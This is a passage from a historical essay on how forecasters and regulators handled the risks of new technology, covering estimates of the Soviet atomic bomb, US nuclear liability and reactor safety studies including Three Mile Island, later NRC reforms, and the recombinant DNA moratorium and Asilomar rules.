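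Baruch made matters worse by concentrating on the veto. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they judged necessary, including going to war, regardless of any veto. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. They think that would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides.

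Calling the bomb unprecedented had a real but limited effect. It helped a proposal for international ownership of a whole industry become official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, which would have been very unlikely for any other weapon. *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) argues that rival groups' ideas about world order and expertise shaped the plans as much as fear of the bomb did. Many of the officials carrying out the policy never accepted that the bomb had changed international politics. They expected the United States to stay well ahead of the Soviet Union for years, so they saw little reason to give anything up.

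### How long the monopoly would last

That expectation came largely from Groves, who gave three different estimates in three months. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects these and many others. The table lists some of them with earlier forecasts from inside the project and later ones from the newly created Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
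|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers | September 1944 | Others could catch up within four years | By 1948 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration | 1948 or 1949 |
| Groves | September 1945 | Up to ten years | By 1955 |
| Groves | October 1945 | Five to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
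| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work were completely secret | 1960 to 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950 to 1953 |
| *First Soviet test* | | | *29 August 1949* |

Groves thought Soviet scientists could work out the physics within a few years, but he doubted that a country ruined by war could build the factories needed for a bomb. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and later wrote that it used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. Another reason for his doubt, which he could not give in public, was that an Anglo-American trust he had helped create controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

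Bethe and Seitz examined whether several countries, including the Soviet Union, France, China and Sweden, met the requirements for building a bomb. They considered each country's motives, scientists, technology, progress so far and access to uranium. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos, where the Americans had designed the bomb.

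The CIA estimated when the Soviets could have a bomb from the pace of the American project. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) quotes a June 1947 report that assumed the Soviets had, at most, a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that, and 31 months after June 1947 is January 1950, the date the report called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested a bomb four months before that date.

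The weak point was the assumption about how far the Soviet program had advanced, and the agency had evidence against it. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it a month. The analysts saw that this suggested two large reactors for making plutonium, but they dismissed the possibility because prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had too little uranium to supply them. In fact, the Soviets were already mining low-grade ore in the Urals. The analysts' forecast became more precise but less accurate as they did more work. Five days before the first Soviet test,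 they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The Franck Report was much more accurate about Soviet uranium than the detailed surveys were, although it drew on much less information. It took an outside view. Without knowing how large the Soviet deposits were, it judged it very unlikely that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land had no large reserves.

Gordin finds that people with more secret information generally predicted that the Soviet bomb would take longer, and were less accurate. Groves gave most weight to the obstacles, above all a uranium shortage he knew about from secret information. These obstacles did slow the Soviet project, more than the physics did, but Groves did not allow for how far Stalin would go to overcome them by starving the civilian economy of resources, searching Central Asia for ore and taking factories from occupied Europe. Groves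 also seems to have left Soviet spying in the Manhattan Project out of his estimates, though he knew more about it than anyone else.

Bush and Conant were important exceptions to this pattern. They had overseen the bomb project and still thought that others could catch up in four years, so access to secrets did not by itself lead people to forecast a long monopoly. Secrecy also did harm by protecting Groves from criticism, because he could tell opponents that they did not know what he knew. Zaidi and Dafoe report that security rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from arguing effectively against him, and that Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves.

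By the late 1940s many forecasters had settled on "five years", but they did not all mean the same thing by it. It could be the time until the Soviets understood the design, ran a reactor, tested a bomb, had a stockpile or could hit an American city, and few forecasters specified which. The starting point also moved, because people who had said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Gordin points out that both of the CIA's 1948 dates fit the formula, since mid-1950 was five years after the first American explosion and mid-1953 was five years after the forecast. The apparent agreement made people more confident than the reasoning behind it justified.

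The only precedent for building a bomb was the American project, which had taken about three and a half years. Counting the same period from August 1945 gives early 1949, about six months before the first Soviet test. A single case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the only other known serious attempt, Germany's, had failed. Still, this crude calculation comes closer than any forecast in the table except that of Franck and colleagues. In June 1947 the CIA used the same precedent to calculate a date of January 1950, which was slightly closer, but it treated this only as the earliest possible date, and by 1948 it thought mid-1953 the most probable.

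### What came of the other predictions

Franck and colleagues, Stimson and Truman all correctly predicted an arms race if countries failed to agree on control. The United States and later the Soviet Union built up their stockpiles, from fewer than 20 bombs in total in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Franck and colleagues expected the race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and they were nearly right, since Stalin sped up the Soviet project in August 1945. Historians cannot tell from the record whether Stimson's direct approach would have prevented the race, but what they know of Stalin suggests that it would not have.

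The scientists were also right that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years; it did so for four. Their technical forecasts were less accurate. Franck and colleagues hoped to make reactor fuel useless for bombs by diluting it with other isotopes, a process called denaturing, and the 1946 consultants based part of their plan on the same idea. Other scientists criticised it almost at once, and it never worked well enough to rely on. The consultants also wrote that people might never learn to reproduce on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in November 1952.

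The most important prediction was that only world control could prevent catastrophe. Franck and colleagues thought an arms race was likely to lead to war, and the only effective protection they could think of besides world control was moving industry and people out of the big cities. Governments created no world authority and did not disperse their cities, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

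How much the absence of nuclear war since 1945 counts against the prediction depends on how large a risk it implied. If the chance of nuclear war had been one percent every year, the world would still have had about a 44 percent chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one. At five percent a year, the chance would have been under two percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the belief that an uncontrolled arms race would soon end in war, but only weak evidence that the danger was small.

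It also makes the comparison with gas, which Stimson rejected, look better than he thought. Countries with nuclear weapons kept their methods secret, tried to stay ahead of one another and relied on mutual caution, which is how Stimson said governments had treated gas. They have spent far more on nuclear weapons than they ever spent on gas, and a failure of caution would do far more harm. But the comparison was a better forecast of how governments would behave than the claim that the bomb fitted no old concept.

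When countries did agree on controls, they chose more ordinary ones. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Eisenhower wanted the agency to be a much reduced version of the 1946 authority, holding a common stock of nuclear material. Instead, its main work became promoting civil uses of nuclear technology and inspecting plants that countries owned themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection, in return for access to civil technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept theirs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

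This is close to the system the consultants had unanimously rejected, in which countries ran their own plants under a pledge backed by inspectors. The treaty avoided the dispute over who should disarm first because it set no date by which nuclear powers had to give up their weapons. Some of the consultants' objections proved sound. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors before the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

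Even so, only nine countries had nuclear weapons by the early 2020s. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The consultants were right that inspection could not guarantee security, but they underestimated what an imperfect system could achieve. Besides the treaty, American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also helped limit the spread, because they gave those countries less reason to build their own bombs.

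## Civil nuclear power, from the first insurance law to today

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress ended the government monopoly it had created eight years earlier and allowed American companies to own reactors. Few companies wanted to build one without insurance, and insurers could not work out what to charge. Insurers normally base premiums on the number and size of past losses, but no company had yet run a commercial reactor, and nobody knew how bad the first loss might be. The insurance companies offered to pool $60 million of cover for each plant, an unusually large sum at the time, but would go no higher. The industry itself cited the hazard and its lack of a record when it asked for government help.

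### A limit on liability

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how much damage a reactor accident could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. They calculated the effects of the worst accident they thought possible at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, which is small by later standards. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, gives the upper figures for a reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries, $7 billion of damage and contamination over 150,000 square miles. The scientists reached these figures by assuming that half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped into the air.

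They thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but they could not measure how unlikely. Some of the experts they consulted refused to give a number because they thought any number would be meaningless. Others put the chance of a major accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. This range made it hard for insurers to set a premium. For a $7 billion loss, a fair annual premium per reactor for that accident alone would have been anywhere from $7 to $70,000.

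Power companies cited the study as a reason for help, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that summer with little controversy, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. The act required the owner of a large reactor to buy all the private insurance available, then $60 million. The government would cover up to $500 million of further damage, and total liability for one accident was capped at the combined $560 million. James Ramey, the joint committee's executive director, had proposed the $500 million as a compromise between companies that wanted unlimited cover and members of Congress who wanted no government programme at all. The figure was not based on any estimate of damage, and the $560 million total was eight percent of the worst case in WASH-740.

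Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years, by which time it expected reactors to have a record that insurers could use. Instead, it has repeatedly extended the act, most recently in 2024, to 2065. Experience did change who pays. Owners now buy $500 million of private cover for each site, and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the whole insurance pool at more than $16 billion. Most of that is a promise by all reactor owners to contribute after an accident at any plant, up to a maximum of $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Liability is still capped, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage above the cap.

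### Calculation in place of experience

By the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was licensing reactors several times larger than the one in WASH-740. Brookhaven's scientists had reworked their estimate in 1965 and found that an accident at a larger reactor might kill 45,000 people, a result the AEC did not release until 1973. The AEC still had no good estimate of how likely such an accident was, so in 1972 it asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study of the question. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975, published the final version that October as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

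Rasmussen's team had no record of meltdowns at commercial plants, so it estimated how often one would happen from records of broken valves, pumps and diesel generators. It combined the rates of these failures using methods from the American defence and space programmes. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system or a person could succeed or fail. A fault tree works backwards from one of those failures to the broken parts and mistakes that could cause it.

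Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relief valve sticks open once in every 50 years of a reactor's operation and cooling water escapes. Either of two emergency pumps can replace the water, but each fails to start three times in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. Both would also stop if they lost their shared power supply, which has a probability of 0.0001. The fault tree combines these into a probability of about 0.001 that neither pump works. Suppose also that one time in 100 the operators misread their instruments and turn off working pumps. The event tree then has three paths.

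| Path | Probability per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A pump starts and the operators leave it on | 0.02 × 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0198 | Core safe |
| A pump starts and the operators turn it off | 0.02 × 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002 | Core damaged |
| Both pumps fail | 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 | Core damaged |

The two bad paths add up to 0.00022, or one damaged core in about 4,500 reactor-years. Operator error accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the risk, and its rate is also the hardest input to measure. If operators made the mistake one time in ten, the result would be one damaged core in about 500 reactor-years. The figure for the pumps is uncertain too, because it assumes that nothing but the power supply can disable both at once. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables, and the fire disabled several backup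 cooling systems together.

Rasmussen's team estimated one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years and expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none outside the plant. In its worst case, which it put at about one in a billion reactor-years, 3,300 people would die soon afterwards and 45,000 would suffer radiation sickness. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian campaign group CCNR, also reports these figures. The study's summary compared the risks from 100 reactors with those from aircraft crashes, dam failures, fires and other familiar disasters. According to the text the NRC published, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people and about 1,000 times more likely to cause comparable property damage.

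The summary thus compared reactors with other hazards, whereas the insurers had treated them as different. The comparison was uneven because the figures for reactors were calculated, while dams and aircraft had long records of real disasters. It also counted only deaths soon after an accident. The study's worst case included about 45,000 later deaths from cancer, nearly fourteen times the number of early deaths.

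In 1978 a group under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. The reviewers admired the method and wanted the agency to use it more. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team had generally put it at a factor of five either way. The reviewers also noticed that the team had traced much of the risk to small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, and that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

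### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump supplying cooling water stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* describes. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators cut them back because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They had been trained to take this as a sign of too much water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

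Operators at Davis-Besse, a new plant near Toledo, Ohio, had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier. Devanney explains in *A Little Background* that its reactor was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island and was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of its power and someone shut off the leak after about 20 minutes.

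Davis-Besse was a precursor event, a small failure that shows how a larger one could happen. People recognised it as one, and Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated it. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning, in the words of the President's Commission, "fell between the cracks". Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the owner of Three Mile Island later claimed $4 billion from the NRC for failing to pass on the news from Davis-Besse, and the agency rejected the claim.

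The accident destroyed the reactor but did little measurable harm outside it. The average dose to people living nearby was about one millirem, a tenth of the dose from a typical chest X-ray. In 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 plaintiffs for lack of evidence that any had received a dose large enough to affect their health. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which stayed below the liability cap.

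Rasmussen's team had been right that a core could melt without killing anyone outside the plant. Its estimate of how often this would happen looks less accurate. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by 1979, so at the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one by then was about 2.5 percent. The accident was surprising but possible at that rate, and a single accident cannot establish the true rate. It is more consistent with the wider uncertainty that Lewis's group had insisted on.

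### Large accidents and ordinary faults

Kemeny's commission thought regulators had concentrated on the wrong accident. They judged a design mainly by whether it could withstand a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. This would happen too quickly for people to respond, so engineers built equipment that acted automatically. A small leak develops slowly and leaves the important decisions to the operators, and nobody had prepared them for it. The commission also thought years without harm to the public had turned the belief that plants were safe enough into a conviction.

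This criticism is largely fair, with two qualifications. First, Three Mile Island had emergency pumps and a strong containment building because engineers had worried about the largest accidents. The pumps would have saved the core if the operators had left them alone, and the building contained nearly all of the most dangerous radioactive material. Second, Rasmussen's team, which was studying catastrophes, had correctly identified small leaks and human error as risks. The damage came from reducing catastrophe to one dramatic sequence of events and assuming that preparing for the worst would also cover milder faults.

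Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation. Afterwards the power companies founded an institute to share reports of faults and inspect one another's plants, and the NRC began a programme to search operating reports for precursors to accidents, as Lewis's group had recommended. Both measures relied on a record that existed before 1979 but that most operators had not read.

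### Did separate rules pay?

By then, nuclear exceptionalism had produced a special regulator and special liability rules and radiation limits. Its defenders point to the safety record. Bodansky (2004) lists only two reactor accidents that caused clearly identifiable deaths. Three workers died at an army test reactor at Idaho Falls in 1961, and 31 plant workers and firefighters died within about two months of the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Estimates of later cancers from Chernobyl run into the thousands. The Chernobyl reactor lacked the kind of containment building that American regulators required, which is good evidence that at least this rule mattered.

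Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* puts the cost of Chernobyl to the former Soviet Union at more than three times the combined economic benefit of all other Soviet nuclear plants between 1954 and 1990. After three cores melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, more than 100,000 people left their homes. Defenders of nuclear regulation can reasonably argue that these losses justify stricter rules than the death toll alone would suggest.

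Critics answer that regulators made reactors too expensive to build and left the country burning coal and gas, whose pollution has killed far more people than reactors have. Of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, companies completed 133. Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. But regulation explains only part of this decline. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, many because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and interest rates had risen. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only some of that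 increase.

The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. The evidence for containment buildings and sharing fault reports is strong, but it does not show that every later requirement was worth its cost. Exceptional treatment also helped the industry at times, since the liability cap spared it costs that other businesses bear.

In *Being Nuclear* (2012), the historian Gabrielle Hecht argues that deciding what counts as "nuclear" is a political choice, which physics does not settle. A 1995 American government report on the spread of nuclear weapons did not list Niger, Gabon or Namibia among countries with nuclear activities, although all three mined uranium. Eight years later, President George W. Bush's case for invading Iraq treated uranium from Niger as nuclear. Mining companies and governments often preferred to treat uranium as an ordinary ore because that made it easier to sell.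 Many African miners worked without the monitoring that reactor workers received, although the mines contained radon, a radioactive gas that damages the lungs. Hecht's cases suggest that governments applied the special rules where the word "nuclear" suited them, so the people under the strictest rules were not always those at most risk.

### The 2025 order and the radiation rules

President Donald Trump took the critics' side in an executive order of 23 May 2025, which the Federal Register (2025) printed as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the drawbacks of doing so. He told the agency to finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months, to take no more than 18 months to decide any future application for a new reactor, and to reconsider how it estimates the harm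 from small doses of radiation.

The NRC uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays, or roughly 10,000 millirem. Below that, the effect is too small to separate from other causes, so the model, like WASH-1400, relies on calculation where experience is lacking. If 100,000 people each received 100 millirem, the yearly limit for the public, the model would predict five extra cancer deaths, at the usual rate of about five per 10,000 person-rem. No study could reliably detect five extra deaths in a population where about 20,000 people would die of solid cancers anyway.

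In *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls the model "biological nonsense" because the body repairs damage to DNA. But in July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model, saying that no alternative had enough scientific support (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). It did propose to drop a requirement that follows from the model, that users of radioactive material keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when already under the legal limit. Workers could still receive no more than 5 rem (5,000 millirem) in most years. Below that limit, employers would have fixed duties, such as training workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitoring those who might receive more than 0.5 rem.

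The NRC argued that inspectors and companies had come to read "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and had spent money on reductions too small to matter. In 2021 it had rejected petitions to abolish the requirement, on the grounds that the rule asked only for reasonable effort. It now wrote that this was still true but that the rule had worked badly in practice, and that Trump's order gave it the opportunity to change the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People's Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?* concedes that "reasonably achievable" has no legal definition, but defends the principle as the best available method. Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the group, warned that the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, particularly through looser limits on radioactive emissions, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

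The NRC expects the change to save the plants, hospitals and other users it covers only about $9.53 million a year in total, though it says it could not quantify every benefit. The last two American reactors to open together cost more than $30 billion. If the NRC's estimate is even roughly right, the requirement cannot have been a major reason so few companies build reactors. In August the NRC's chairman, Nieh (2026), refused a senator's request for a public comment period longer than 45 days.

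Other changes concern how much the NRC should rely on precedent. In October 2026 it finalized a rule that lets companies support a licence application with results from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. Applicants must identify any differences between the test and commercial reactors that could affect safety. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts with a rule that directs the committee towards first-of-a-kind designs and other "truly novel or noteworthy" matters, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

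In 1957 the whole nuclear industry received special treatment partly because reactors were new. The NRC now wants to reserve its closest review for whatever is still new. This makes sense for large water-cooled reactors, which have operated for decades, but Nieh expects little to change at those plants. He expects the clearer radiation rules to help companies that are designing smaller reactors. Many of these designs use other coolants and have run only as prototypes, if at all, so much of the evidence on severe accidents will again come from calculation. The committee's value will depend on whether officials recognise which features of these designs the existing operating record does not cover.

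## Recombinant DNA, from the 1974 pause to the relaxed rules

Nuclear engineers had no record of meltdowns, but they could calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Molecular biologists had no comparable data in the early 1970s, when they learned to combine genes from unrelated organisms. The scientists developing the technique were the first to warn that it might be dangerous. In 1974 they postponed some of their own experiments, and in 1975 they agreed on safety rules at a conference in California. By the early 1980s most of them thought they had overestimated the danger, and the American government had relaxed most of the rules.

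### How the technique works

Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, planned the key experiments in Waikiki in November 1972. *DNA cloning* (Cohen, 2013) describes what they did. Bacteria make enzymes that cut up foreign DNA. One of these, EcoRI, cuts at a particular sequence of six bases, the chemical units of DNA. Because there are four bases, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six, so the enzyme cuts about once every 4,100 bases and leaves pieces long enough to hold a few genes.

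The enzyme EcoRI cuts the two strands of DNA at slightly different points, leaving each piece with a short single-stranded tail at either end. Because all the tails match, a piece from one organism will stick to a piece from any other, and a second enzyme seals the join. Cohen and Boyer attached the piece they wanted to copy to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria reproduce along with their own. They treated *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, with calcium chloride to let DNA into the cells, then mixed in the plasmids. Cohen estimated in *The Manipulation of Genes* that only about one cell in a million takes up a plasmid. But if the plasmid carries an antibiotic-resistance gene, the antibiotic kills all the other cells, and every descendant of the survivor carries the new DNA.

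The first experiments joined DNA from two *E. coli* plasmids. Cohen and his technician Annie Chang then moved a penicillin resistance gene from *Staphylococcus aureus*, an unrelated bacterium, into *E. coli*. They chose a gene that would not create a new danger, since *E. coli* with the same combination of resistances were already common. Later in 1973 the two laboratories and their colleagues inserted frog genes into *E. coli*.

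Biologists already knew that viruses and plasmids could carry genes between related bacteria. They did not know whether DNA from a distant species would survive in a bacterium, and many thought evolution had created barriers against it. In 1975 Cohen wrote that "natural barriers" normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes, and that these barriers were poorly understood but fundamentally important. The claim of novelty was therefore about how genes could be combined. Any claim about harm was inferred from that, because nobody knew what the new combinations would do.

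### A warning from inside the field

The first objection to recombinant DNA research came in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to complain that the bacterium lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the experiment and never carried it out. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the halt to work with tumour viruses inadvertently left an opening for Boyer and Cohen, who used plasmids.

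There was already some evidence about SV40, a virus that had contaminated early polio vaccine given to several million people. At a conference that Berg organised in January 1973, scientists reported no apparent change in these people's cancer rates. This was reassuring about the virus, though the follow-up was incomplete. It was less relevant to Pollack's worry that a gut bacterium might go on multiplying the viral DNA.

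In June 1973 Boyer described the new results at a research meeting in New Hampshire, and someone in the audience remarked that researchers could now put together any DNA they wanted. The next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned in the letter that scientists might create hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They also mentioned possible benefits for medicine and asked the academy to set up a committee, which Berg later led.

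Berg's committee published its own letter in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better or could prevent the new molecules from spreading. One was giving bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" experiments with ordinary animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to draw up guidelines and called for an international conference.

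The moratorium was narrow, voluntary and temporary, but the public did not see it that way. A few weeks before the academy's press conference, the *New York Times* had written optimistically about the technique's uses in medicine and farming. Afterward, attention shifted abruptly to the dangers. Cohen thinks people reasoned that if the researchers were worried, the dangers must be horrific. Scientists had so rarely restricted their own work that the moratorium itself looked like evidence of danger, although Berg's committee had found no harmful organism.

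### New organisms and familiar precautions

About 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen whom to invite. On the second day James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer immediately asked what had changed in the past six months. There was little new evidence in either direction. On the last morning the participants accepted a provisional statement with four or five votes against, including those of Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

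The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) let most work resume under safeguards. Its basic principle was to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
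| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the host more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Those with a real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption, such as cloning random pieces of mammal DNA | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened host bacteria |
| High | Those whose effects could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

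Scientists would postpone a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The rankings were guesses, and Berg and colleagues conceded that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They ranked DNA from mammals and birds as riskier than DNA from frogs or insects because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This was plausible, but nobody had measured it. They expected to revise the rankings, and wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less probable than they suspected.

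Almost all the physical precautions came from existing work with dangerous microbes. Clinical laboratories already followed the rules for minimal risk, and engineers had designed the high-risk facilities for highly infectious agents. The conference's working group on viruses proposed using the National Cancer Institute's rules for tumour viruses. The main addition was biological containment, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting. This meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous.

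The scientists thus treated the organisms as new but handled them with old methods, which they mostly lacked experience in using. The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most early researchers in the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know how to avoid infecting themselves (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked members of the working group on plasmids to raise their hands if they had handled bacteria capable of causing an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Medicine's long record with such bacteria was the most relevant precedent, and few of the people ranking the risks knew it well.

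That record was only partly reassuring. The NIH building Berg visited in 1971 to ask colleagues about his experiment was dedicated to scientists who had died of infections caught in the laboratory or the field.

### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge board

The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, and they banned some experiments outright. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement in several respects. Some experiments that the guidelines allowed in principle had to wait for a strain of *E. coli* weakened for biological containment. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama needed well over a year to produce one that the NIH would certify.

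The guidelines applied only to scientists with NIH funding. In November 1976 two environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned the government to extend them to everyone and to hold public hearings. They pointed out that many members of the committee that drafted the rules were doing the research themselves, and that the public could not comment until February 1976, when a draft was already complete. NIH staff then condensed the outside comments into ten typed pages of questions for the same committee.

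Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a larger say. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and in the summer of 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings. The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend experiments at the two highest containment levels, and the city appointed a review board of residents who did no recombinant DNA research. A former mayor who ran a heating-oil business chaired the board, and its members included a nurse and an engineer.

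After about four months of testimony from both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work proceed. It added conditions to the NIH rules, such as monitoring whether the bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and it wanted a city committee to oversee all such research, whoever paid for it. The council turned these recommendations into an ordinance in February, which closed the gap for private research before Congress did anything about it. The board's members had no stake in the research and reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which is some evidence that the Asilomar bargain was reasonable.

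### Was there a natural barrier?

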